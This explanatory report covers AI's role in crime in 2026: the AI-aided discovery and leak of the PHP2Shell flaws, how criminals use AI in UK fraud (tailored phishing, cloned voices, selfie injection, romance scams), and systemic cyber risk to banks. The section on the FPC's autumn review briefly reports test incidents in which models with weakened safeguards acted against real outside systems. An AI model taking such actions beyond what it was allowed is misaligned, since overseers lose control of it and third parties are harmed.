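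AI supplied the working attack on PHP. Calif, a security firm, began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 with money from OpenAI, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a reliable way to break in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, followed with its own report on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. Wiz thinks the flaws lasted more than a decade because exploiting them took complex technical work, which AI made easier.

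OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch flaws of this size before criminals do. Calif more modestly said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. Its view of the model's role is plausible, since PHP's maintainers had also scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year but made the repair their top priority only after Calif's report. AI's main contribution was to turn a worry that people had argued about since 2024 into a demonstration that they couldn't ignore. Models' ability to write exploits makes them dangerous, but in this case it also gave defenders a reason to act quickly.

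Calif took 12 days to find its attack. PHP's maintainers needed another 71 to fix the flaw and release the patch, although they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. During those weeks, OpenAI found more ways to exploit the flaw, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was among the companies that prepared protections in advance, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because current models can quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit.

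### The leak and the emergency release

The maintainers had planned to release the patches on 22 October, but at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. It also reports that early the next day Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance to prepare its customers, released software containing the fix before the agreed time. For a few hours, attackers could reverse-engineer the fix while most PHP users had no way to install it. Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.

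PHP brought the release forward by a day and published the patches at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak. Ondřej Surý prepared the installable packages as a volunteer (EconoTimes, *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026), so a good deal of the web depended on one person's unpaid work to get the patches.

The secret may have got out even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) and InfoQ reported that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the public leak and four days before the patches. Either someone had carelessly let the details out, or an outsider had found the flaws independently. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That can still be true, since the first reports date from August, but defenders had lost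 their two-month head start by the time the patch was available.

The NCSC and the European Union's cyber security service advised organisations to take systems offline, and the FBI gave similar advice to operators who couldn't update immediately. Scribner put the number of sites that went offline in the dozens, and Greig in the hundreds. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The British prime minister's office said some limited government services might go offline, but no large critical ones that the public used. Finland and Japan also had disruption. Most of the visible immediate harm came from these precautions, not from criminals.

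### What attacks followed?

By the morning of 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts by attackers, from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. The busiest hour so far was that morning. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending attack code, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Successes were much rarer. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 on decoy servers, which he had configured to make the attack easier. No organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in. Palo Alto Networks' research group had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in.

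The flaws were difficult to use, even with help from AI. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said the whole industry had been "throwing their token budgets" at PHP2Shell for nearly a week. Asked whether anyone had an exploit that worked reliably on any server, he answered "a firm 'No'". At about the same time, Sanabria found that none of the public exploits seemed to work, and thought defenders had "lucked out" so far.

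Defenders had little time to patch. The head of Trail of Bits, a security company that had also audited PHP, said his firm had a private exploit that worked on ordinary servers with their normal protections switched on. Another researcher took only about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held a $2,000 Bitcoin prize, and then published the method, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026). Deniz, a developer promoting a server management tool, had patched more than 300 websites in 24 hours. A skilled attacker who started at the same time might have reached the last few sites first.

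On the evidence to the end of October, the defenders won, but it was close. They won because friendly researchers found the flaw two months early and the exploit was hard to build. A slow decision, an accidental video and a broken agreement nearly made them lose, and better models would help with few of those failures. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI has since set out for handling flaws that AI finds, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of them first. The plan deals with part of the problem, though Chainguard had received its early copy for a good reason.

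By 3 December the trade press was asking whether the industry had overreacted, and the full headline of Irei's article used the phrase "mass hysteria". The lack of a disaster doesn't show whether it had, because the shutdowns and all-night patching may have prevented one. But it is evidence against the worst fear, that attackers with AI would break into PHP sites everywhere within hours of the leak.

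Patching is still going on, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) reported versions that are no longer supported, though not all of these are necessarily open to attack. For some of these old versions, the PHP project published only a minimal source-code fix, which owners have to build into their systems themselves.

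Operators who had stayed up all night to patch PHP in October had to patch again a month later. Another serious flaw became public two days after the emergency release, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. For those four weeks, site owners had to rely on switching off the feature that tracks file uploads. Arghire (2026) also reported, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, that a flaw in how PHP stores visitors' sessions, nicknamed phpAfterShell by 23 November, reopened PHP2Shell's route into a server.

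## How do criminals use AI in fraud, and how much of it is there?

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money themselves, which a software update can't prevent. The bank sees its own customer entering the right passcode on their usual phone. Victims in the UK lost £316m this way in the first half of 2026, 22% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In unauthorised fraud, the other main kind, somebody else makes the payment, for example with stolen card details.

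In an assessment of the fraud reports they received in the year to March 2026, the City of London Police say criminals use AI to support existing types of fraud. For example, criminals have long sold fake investments, and they can now use AI to generate videos of celebrities recommending them.

### From the first message to the missing money

Investment fraud made up the largest share of the reports in the police assessment that mentioned AI. Victims commonly described videos in which a celebrity seemed to promote an investment, and others mentioned cloned voices, altered images, fake websites and chatbots. One victim saw a celebrity video on social media. A trading platform then showed the victim's apparent profits, and the criminals encouraged further payments. The victim later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated.

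Many scams start with a text or an email. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes criminals using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or bank details through such messages. Poor spelling used to make many of these messages easy to spot, but a model spells correctly in dozens of languages. If the criminal has bought stolen data, the model can also mention the recipient's employer or a recent purchase.

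If a victim reads out the one-time passcode that their bank has texted them, the criminal can add the victim's card to a digital wallet on another phone. The payments that follow look approved, so the bank may not notice anything odd. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, describes this as a common way to misuse cards.

Criminals can use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble or a manager who needs an urgent transfer. They might also fool a bank, because some telephone banking services recognise customers by their voices. Victims have told the police they believe criminals got past such checks with cloned audio. This can't have worked often in 2025, when losses through telephone banking fell by 53% to £7.9m, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice-recognition software and partly to the decline in telephone banking.

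Criminals also need their own bank accounts. Someone opening an account on a phone typically photographs an identity document and their face, and AI can generate both images. In a "selfie injection", the criminal feeds a prepared image or video into the bank's app in place of the live camera picture. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, describe these methods in a foreword to UK Finance's report.

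It is hard to tell how often forged identities succeed. Identity fraud cases in a database run by the non-profit Cifas rose by 9% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000, but "false identity" cases fell by 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*. Cifas is still increasingly concerned about synthetic identities, which mix real and invented details. The fall could mean that criminals are submitting fewer fakes, or that more fakes are getting through.

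Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, more than any other type of APP fraud, because the criminal builds up trust and usually starts with small sums. A chatbot can keep up thousands of these relationships at once, far more than a person could, and can refer back to personal details each victim has shared. Police have warned that criminals use AI-generated images and messages to support fake dating profiles, and many of these romances now lead to a fake investment, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*. The bank sees a customer making a series of modest payments, and the customer may insist that everything is fine if asked.

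Finally, the criminals have to move the money before a bank can freeze it. They often send it through money mules, people who let others use their accounts, or turn it into cryptocurrency. There is less evidence that they use AI at this stage, apart from the fake faces and documents used to open accounts. They can recruit mules, such as students with overdrafts, without it. BioCatch and Verafin say reported mule activity rose by 16% in 2025, but they don't say how much of it involved AI.

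### Why cheaper messages mean more targets

A scam is profitable when the share of people who fall for it, multiplied by their average loss, is greater than the cost of contacting each person. AI can raise both the share and the loss by making the scam more convincing, but a lower cost of contact is enough to change whom criminals approach.

Suppose a gang pays workers £4 for each person they research and write to. If one in 500 well-off pensioners sends £5,000, the gang receives an average of £10 per pensioner contacted, a profit of £6. If one in 1,000 students sends £500, it would receive an average of only 50p per student contacted and lose £3.50, so it doesn't target students.

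If a model does the research and writing for 5p per person approached, the gang makes an average of £9.95 on each pensioner and 45p on each student. It can write to 100,000 students for £5,000 and take a total of £50,000 from 100 of them. Students are now worth approaching, even though the scam is no more convincing and they are no more gullible than before.

Real gangs have other costs, which can cancel the saving. If one student in 20 writes back and each conversation takes £12 of a worker's time, the conversations cost 60p per student contacted, more than the 50p each student brings in. The gang needs the model to handle the conversations too, so automating them could matter more than writing better first messages.

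If criminals are now approaching people who weren't worth the trouble before, attempts should rise faster than successful frauds, and the average loss should fall. Attempts do seem to have risen faster. BioCatch's data from nine UK financial institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, while UK Finance recorded only 7% more APP cases. Better blocking by banks could also explain the difference, and BioCatch has an interest in making attempts look numerous.

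The average loss per authorised push payment (APP) case rose in 2025, from about £2,090 to about £2,320. In the first half of 2026, cases rose by 25% and losses by 22% from a year earlier, so the average fell slightly. That is at most weak evidence of the shift towards smaller targets.

### Experiments on phishing and cloned voices

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. In the group that received ordinary mass-produced phishing, 12% clicked on a link. The click rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and also 54% for emails by an AI system that looked up each person online and wrote the message itself. When the AI system had some human help, the rate was 56%.

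The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it can't show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. But the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. It came from tailoring the emails, which the human experts did about as well, but AI could do the same work for less money. The 54% also counts clicks, which may not lead to payments, so it shouldn't be used in the sum about pensioners and students.

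A later test produced a much lower figure. For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The drop doesn't mean that AI got worse, because the two experiments used different people and emails, but it does suggest that chatbot-written emails don't always work.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a voice clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI-generated voice as fake only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

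In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues played people 80 voices, half of them AI-generated. Listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and only 62% of the real ones to be human. Once people know that a voice might be fake, they seem to doubt real voices almost as much as cloned ones.

These tests could understate the danger, because the listeners knew they were looking for fakes and weren't frightened for a relative on a bad phone line. They could also overstate it, because a parent has heard their daughter's voice for years and can ask the caller something a stranger wouldn't know. The software has had more than a year to improve since these results came out.

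### What the known cases look like

In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, all of them were fake. The worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200m, about £20m.

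The call worked because it removed a reasonable suspicion. For years, the standard advice about a strange email from the boss has been to check by speaking to them. It is safer to ring the boss back on a number the company already has, because the criminals don't control who answers.

In another case, announced in October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance and investment scam that had taken about US$46m. The gang created online dating personas of attractive women and used face-swapping software when a victim asked for a video call. It then steered the victims, men in several countries, to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The gang used AI for only part of the work and still needed many human staff.

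AI developers see a different part of this fraud because some criminals use their products. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers in languages including English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The messages offered high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts, but victims then had to pay fees to keep earning. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that helped people run romance scams and advertised more than 10,000 monthly users.

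The developers' reports are good evidence of how criminals use AI, but they can't show how much they steal with it. A developer can see what someone asks its model to write, but usually not whether a victim paid. It also can't see what criminals do with open-weight models.

### How much fraud is there in the UK?

The best measure of fraud against individuals is a survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates 4.5 million frauds in England and Wales from its survey for the year to June 2026, up 11% from 4.1 million a year earlier. That is about 46% of the 9.7 million crimes in its headline total, which excludes sexual offences, stalking and all crimes against businesses.

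Fraud's share was 31% in the year to September 2016, according to the Home Office. Much of the increase since then is due to a fall in other crime. Between the survey for the year to March 2017 and the latest one, fraud rose by about a third, from 3.4 million incidents, while everything else in the headline total fell from about 7.8 million to 5.2 million. Even if fraud hadn't risen, its share would have grown from 30% to about 40%.

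The survey also covers computer misuse, its name for hacking and viruses, which is cyber-dependent crime. There were 817,000 incidents, up 23% in a year but still less than half the 2017 level. Fraud and computer misuse together make up about 55% of the total. In July, the City of London Police commissioner, Pete O'Doherty, gave a slightly lower figure for fraud and cyber crime, "nearly 50 per cent of all crime", according to Police Professional's *Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police* (2026).

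Around 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the survey for the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those, according to the ONS. The latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, in which criminals usually obtain or use someone's account or card details. They may have used AI to get the details, but many such frauds involve no fake voice or long conversation.

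UK Finance reports that its members' customers lost £1.28bn to fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, in just over 4 million cases. A case is one card or account, so a person with two stolen cards counts twice. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4m. Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% to £576.4m, and victims got 61% of that back.

The total for APP fraud hides large changes in opposite directions. These are the losses to each type of scam, in millions of pounds:

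| Type of APP fraud | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | 171.7 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| Goods that never arrive | 64.1 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Fees paid in advance for a false promise | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| Romance | 30.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Impersonating the police or a bank | 137.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| False invoices and changed account details | 56.7 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Impersonating another organisation | 77.5 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
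| Impersonating a company's boss | 12.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Total | 583.2 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

All three kinds of impersonation scam fell in 2025. This suggests that cloned voices weren't driving the increase, because their effect would be most obvious in these scams. Losses to criminals posing as the boss more than halved, to £5.6m. But the Arup worker sent more than three times as much in one case, so a single scam of that size could reverse the fall. UK Finance thinks that, thanks to advertising campaigns and payment warnings, customers now know how a real bank behaves.

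Banks can also check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. This can catch a criminal who pretends to be the victim's solicitor and sends new account details. It is much less useful against a fake investment company, because the victim intends to pay that company and may ignore any warning.

Victims also report AI most often in fake investment scams, in the form of celebrity videos. Losses to these scams rose by 40% in 2025, and AI may well be part of the reason. But UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after the first payment, so many of the scams in the 2025 figure began before that year. Since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse many APP victims, up to £85,000 each, which may have encouraged more people to report fraud.

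APP fraud losses grew slightly faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, and the number of cases grew much faster. Victims lost £126.3m to fake investments, more than half of the previous year's total. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell 2% and cases fell 17%.

Banks stopped £1.68bn of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025 and another £810.5m in the first half of 2026. In both periods that was about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, so the criminals' success rate against the banks' checks barely changed. The figure doesn't cover authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where more persuasive criminals would make the most difference.

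### How much of it involves AI?

In the year to March 2026, the City of London Police received 956 reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. The losses rose from £1.2m to £9.6m. Report Fraud, the national reporting service that the force runs, received 348,944 fraud reports from the public in the year to June 2026. Although the periods differ slightly, these figures suggest that victims identified AI in only about 0.3% of reports.

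The true share is almost certainly higher. Readers can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a well-written email, and people fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. Some victims will wrongly blame AI for an ordinary edited video or a good mimic. That mistake is probably rarer, but it may become more common as people hear more about deepfakes.

Most victims don't report to the police. The survey finds about 13 frauds for every report from the public to Report Fraud. Those who do report may not be typical, since people who lose a lot have more reason to complain and shame may keep others quiet. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts the losses victims reported that year at £879.8m, about four times UK Finance's figure of £221.5m for investment fraud. UK Finance counts only APP fraud that its members have confirmed,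 while victims can report any loss, however they paid.

The reporting system also changed during the year to March 2026. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025 according to the ONS, or in January 2026 according to Police Professional. Reports from the public rose by 15% in the year to June, which the ONS attributes partly to the better system. A 15% rise is too small to explain the increase from 193 to 956, but some of the difference could be because the new service made it easier to mention AI, or because people were hearing more about it.

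A rise in these records does not necessarily mean that AI is causing more fraud. The ONS says the number of reports that UK Finance passed to Report Fraud rose by 79%, to around 1 million, mainly because more of UK Finance's members were taking part.

The United States has a higher count. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the about 1 million complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre recorded in 2025 mentioned AI (2.2%), and they accounted for $893m of the $20.877bn in losses (4.3%). Criminals are unlikely to use AI eight times as often in the United States as in Britain, so much of the difference probably comes from what each service asks and how it sorts the answers.

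The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. iTnews also noted that victims linked AI to only $632m of the $8.6bn lost in investment scams. It took this as a sign that most victims couldn't recognise AI, but it could also mean that most of the scams didn't use it.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, also blames AI without measuring its role. It said AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. The share of APP cases that start online fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025, while AI was spreading, but City AM described that large share as a reflection of scammers using AI. Fake adverts and sellers were common online before chatbots were. UK Finance also has an interest in stressing where scams start, because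 it wants technology companies to help pay for preventing them.

### Before and after April 2026

In his July letter, Bailey wrote that frontier AI may make scams more convincing. If his alarm began with Claude Mythos in April 2026, very little of the UK data is recent enough to test it. The latest ONS survey covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, but June 2025 is the only month that every interview covers, because each person answers for the previous 12 months. UK Finance's figures stop at the end of June 2026. By then, losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud had risen by 19% in a year when nobody outside Anthropic could have used Mythos.

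Older AI may have contributed to that rise, but APP losses in 2025 were slightly below those of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, this year's total will be about £632m, the highest since UK Finance's comparable figures began in 2020.

Scam losses can fall even as AI improves. Australians reported losing A$2.18bn to scams in 2025, according to the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. That was 7.8% more than in 2024 but 29.7% less than in 2022. Criminals targeting Australia could use the same chatbots and voice-cloning tools as those targeting Britain. Losses might have fallen further without AI, but the drop since 2022 shows that other factors can outweigh its effect.

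Payment firms also describe a gradual change. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' apps, reported in June that firms saw fraud becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally" and thought it was growing roughly in line with the number of payments. The feedback was anecdotal, and these payments are only a small part of the total. In an official assessment published in March, the National Assessment Centre (2026) judged only that the threat from fraud had "likely" increased between 2023 and 2025.

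There is also less reason to expect a sudden jump in scams than in break-ins. The models that matched human experts at phishing in 2024 were far weaker than Mythos, and a cloned voice that already fools people can't become much more convincing. A newer model might still help a gang run thousands of long conversations without staff, or research victims in more detail. But the newest models have made much more difference to harder jobs, such as finding an unknown flaw in PHP.

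UK Finance published its latest annual report in June, so its figures for the second half of 2026, the first full half-year after Mythos, may not appear until the middle of 2027. Even those will miss many of the investment and romance scams that began in that period, because the victims won't yet know about the fraud.

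## Could an AI-assisted attack threaten the whole financial system?

Fraud took £1.28bn from the customers of UK Finance's members in 2025, but it didn't endanger the banks themselves, which are profitable enough to refund many victims. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the banks' underlying return on tangible equity, roughly a year's profit as a share of what their shareholders own, was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026. An intruder could do far more harm by stopping a large bank from working, because other banks and their customers depend on it.

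A crime becomes systemic when its effects spread until the financial system can't do its main jobs, such as lending, making payments and looking after savings.

### How one break-in could spread

Suppose intruders get into a large bank on a Thursday night and scramble its account records, and the bank shuts down its systems to contain them. On Friday, a building firm that banks there can't pay its 40 workers, most of whom have accounts at other banks. The bank was also due to send £3bn to other banks that day. They had planned to use the money for their own payments, so they have to borrow or delay those payments. Their customers' payments are late too, even though these banks weren't attacked.

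By Monday, the bank may still own more than it owes but be unable to prove it without its records. Companies with large deposits plan to move them as soon as the bank reopens. Other banks stop lending to it and disconnect their systems from it in case the infection spreads. Each decision is sensible, but together they may cause the bank to fail. Depositors may then start to worry about any bank that uses the same software.

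No bank can repay everyone at once, since it has lent out most of the money. A bank with £100bn of deposits and £25bn in cash and assets it can sell quickly will run out of both if customers withdraw a quarter of their deposits. The Bank of England can lend to a sound bank, which is the usual way to stop a run. But a loan doesn't restore missing records, and without them it is harder to tell whether the bank is sound.

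All this could happen faster at a financial market infrastructure, one of the networks that banks use to pay each other and complete trades, because every bank on the network would lose the service at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an entry in an earlier edition of the government's National Risk Register, describes a scenario in which a hostile state or criminals overwrite hard drives at one of these networks and encrypt both its main system and a backup. The network is completely down for at least a week and partly down for a few more weeks. A full recovery could take months, and some data would probably be permanently lost.

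In the latest register, restoring the systems could take years, and many people could withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their account balances, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. The government uses these worst cases for planning, not as predictions. They don't depend on AI, since officials wrote the earlier version before Claude Mythos existed. AI matters if it makes such an attack more likely or lets the same attacker hit several firms at once.

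### Ten banks and one supplier

Several firms are much more likely to fail together when they depend on the same thing. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. They might run separate systems that fail independently, or they might all rely on one supplier that has a 2% chance of failing and whose failure would cause an outage at all ten.

| Chance in a year | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
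|---|---|---|
| A particular bank has an outage | 2% | 2% |
| At least one bank does | 18% | 2% |
| Three or more banks do | 0.09% | 2% |
| All ten banks do | 1 in 98 quadrillion | 2% |

The chance of all ten failing is one in 50 with the shared supplier, but practically zero (0.02¹⁰) with separate systems. The outages would also happen at the same moment with the shared supplier, whereas separate systems could fail in different months.

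A bank's own risk manager sees a 2% risk either way, so managing one bank's risk well doesn't solve the problem, and it can make it worse. A big cloud company probably has better security than a small bank could afford. If moving to the supplier cut each bank's risk from 2% to 0.5%, all ten would be right to move, but the chance of losing all ten together would rise from almost zero to one in 200.

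Real banks fall between these extremes. They use several suppliers, and a cloud company can lose one data centre without losing the rest. A shared flaw is also less dangerous than a shared supplier, because each bank can install the patch itself. If each of the ten banks has a 30% chance of still being unpatched when a working exploit appears, three are exposed on average. That is still a lot, given that the chance of three outages in a year was less than one in a thousand when the banks had separate systems and unrelated failures.

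A human gang might have had time to attack only one of the three exposed banks before the others caught up. AI's speed and low price could let someone with a capable model attack all three at once, much as the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several cheap attacks side by side in November.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) also trace the systemic risk to shared infrastructure and common service providers, and to attacks and defences that move faster than people can respond. They are less worried about new types of attack.

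A critical third party is an outside supplier that many financial firms depend on, such as a big cloud company. Less obvious suppliers may be weaker. In July the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) said trouble could reach several firms at once through smaller shared suppliers, companies that run other firms' IT, common software components and telecoms networks. The UK has a special regime for overseeing critical third parties. The FPC said it was important to put this regime into operation, and asked what to expect of important suppliers that might not qualify for it.

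AI could add another shared dependency. If most banks use the same two or three companies' models to find and fix security flaws, an outage at one of those companies would slow repairs at many banks. Banks that rely on the same model might also miss the same flaws.

### The FPC's three scenarios in July

In its first full assessment, published in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC judged that progress in frontier AI since December had brought "a significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber attacks and system failures. It based this partly on AISI's spring tests. In one puzzle, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program operated, which takes a human expert around 12 hours.

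The rest of the evidence was the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and told the maintainers about 1,596 of them.

The FPC argued that this flood could become a systemic risk even if AI never broke into a well-defended bank. Banks and their suppliers would have to install more patches with less time to test them, and a bad patch can take down a working system. If several banks rushed out the same bad patch, their systems could fail at the same time without any attack. This is the most persuasive part of the assessment because the extra patches have already arrived, so the argument doesn't depend on guessing what criminals will be able to do.

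The FPC was more careful about attacks. It repeated AISI's caution that the test networks had no defenders, but warned firms not to assume that the models' limits would last. The outcome would depend on how much further the models improved, how soon criminals obtained them and how quickly firms learned to fix their flaws. The FPC described three indicative scenarios.

In the best case, defenders stay ahead and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays about the same. Banks put up with constant patching and occasional outages, and attacks on other industries do little damage to bank balance sheets. In the middle case, the large banks defend themselves well, but a smaller supplier or a telecoms company fails and brings several firms down with it. This could happen without a break-in, because a precautionary shutdown at the supplier would have the same effect.

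In the worst scenario, the models improve fast, criminals get them quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog rises sharply, attackers use similar flaws at several firms at once, and suppliers can't help all their clients at the same time. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading, clearing (working out who owes what after a trade) and settlement (handing over the money and the assets). If nobody can tell how bad the damage is, people may lose confidence even in healthy firms.

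The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the FPC's European Union counterpart, went further in the same month. On 7 July it published a warning that frontier models could carry out full-scale cyber attacks autonomously, which it called a "paradigm shift", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The public evidence at that date, which came from undefended test networks, better supported the FPC's wording.

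### Bailey's letter to the G20

As chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Bailey raised the subject in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB published the letter, dated 28 August, on 31 August, two weeks before the police dinner. His previous two letters had concentrated on matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, so the attention to AI was new.

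Bailey probably used "most immediate concern", the phrase that made the headlines, to mean that cyber attacks were the most urgent of AI's dangers, rather than the most urgent of all threats to the world's banks. Reuters' report, by Seers, and The Record both took it to mean the most immediate concern for the global financial system. The FSB (2026) press release first covered the conflict and the danger of a disorderly fall in markets, including Bailey's separate worry about AI share prices and debt. It then turned to frontier AI, where the most immediate concern was the possible effect on cyber risk. The FPC had put this more clearly in July, when it wrote that cyber risk was the most immediate concern "from rapidly advancing frontier AI".

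Bailey wrote that frontier AI may substantially change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Each of these changes could help turn a cyber crime into a financial crisis. If an attack moves faster, a bank has less time to isolate infected systems before other firms are affected. With greater scale, an attacker can target ten firms at once instead of one after another. And if attacks cost less, it becomes worth breaking into small suppliers that weren't worth the expense before.

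He added that this could damage confidence across the whole market, especially because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for worse cases, with "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", and to be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", meaning onto empty machines. Being able to do this is the right preparation for the Cabinet Office's scenario, in which the attackers have wrecked the ordinary backup. In the letter, he also called for safer release of AI models.

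The letter hedges with "may" and "could", as Bailey's July letter to the Daily Mail did, and its argument about suppliers closely follows the FPC's. Bailey chairs both the FPC and the body that issued the letter, and the FPC had cited the IMF on shared dependencies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations reaching the same answer would be.

### What changed in the autumn

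The FPC met again on 25 September, eleven days after the dinner. Its new evidence was the summer's incidents in which models being tested had acted against real outside systems. According to Financial News, the committee said these incidents showed that increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when their safeguards were weakened, and that this reinforced its July view.

"Reinforced" is about right. The incidents added a possible cause of disruption that the July scenarios had largely left out: a model that does damage without a criminal directing it. But they happened during tests with weakened safeguards and provide no evidence of how well a bank would have coped.

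The FPC also said in September that several financial weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble together. The reason it gave was government borrowing costs, not AI. In several advanced economies, those costs had reached levels last seen in 2008. The FPC left the extra capital it requires banks to hold at 2%. Capital absorbs losses, so more of it would help a bank pay for the damage from an attack, but wouldn't get its systems running again.

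By 26 November the FPC had strengthened its wording, saying in the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that developments in AI were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cited more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models, and recent incidents that showed how hard agents were to control, individually and in groups. It also said that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

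The mention of open-weight models is the most important change for crime. In July, the FPC treated them as a medium-term issue and thought limits on access to closed models would give defenders some time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 later that month, and it completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, so some of that time had already gone.

In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Because that figure combines both levels, it doesn't show how many firms expected a high impact. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test.

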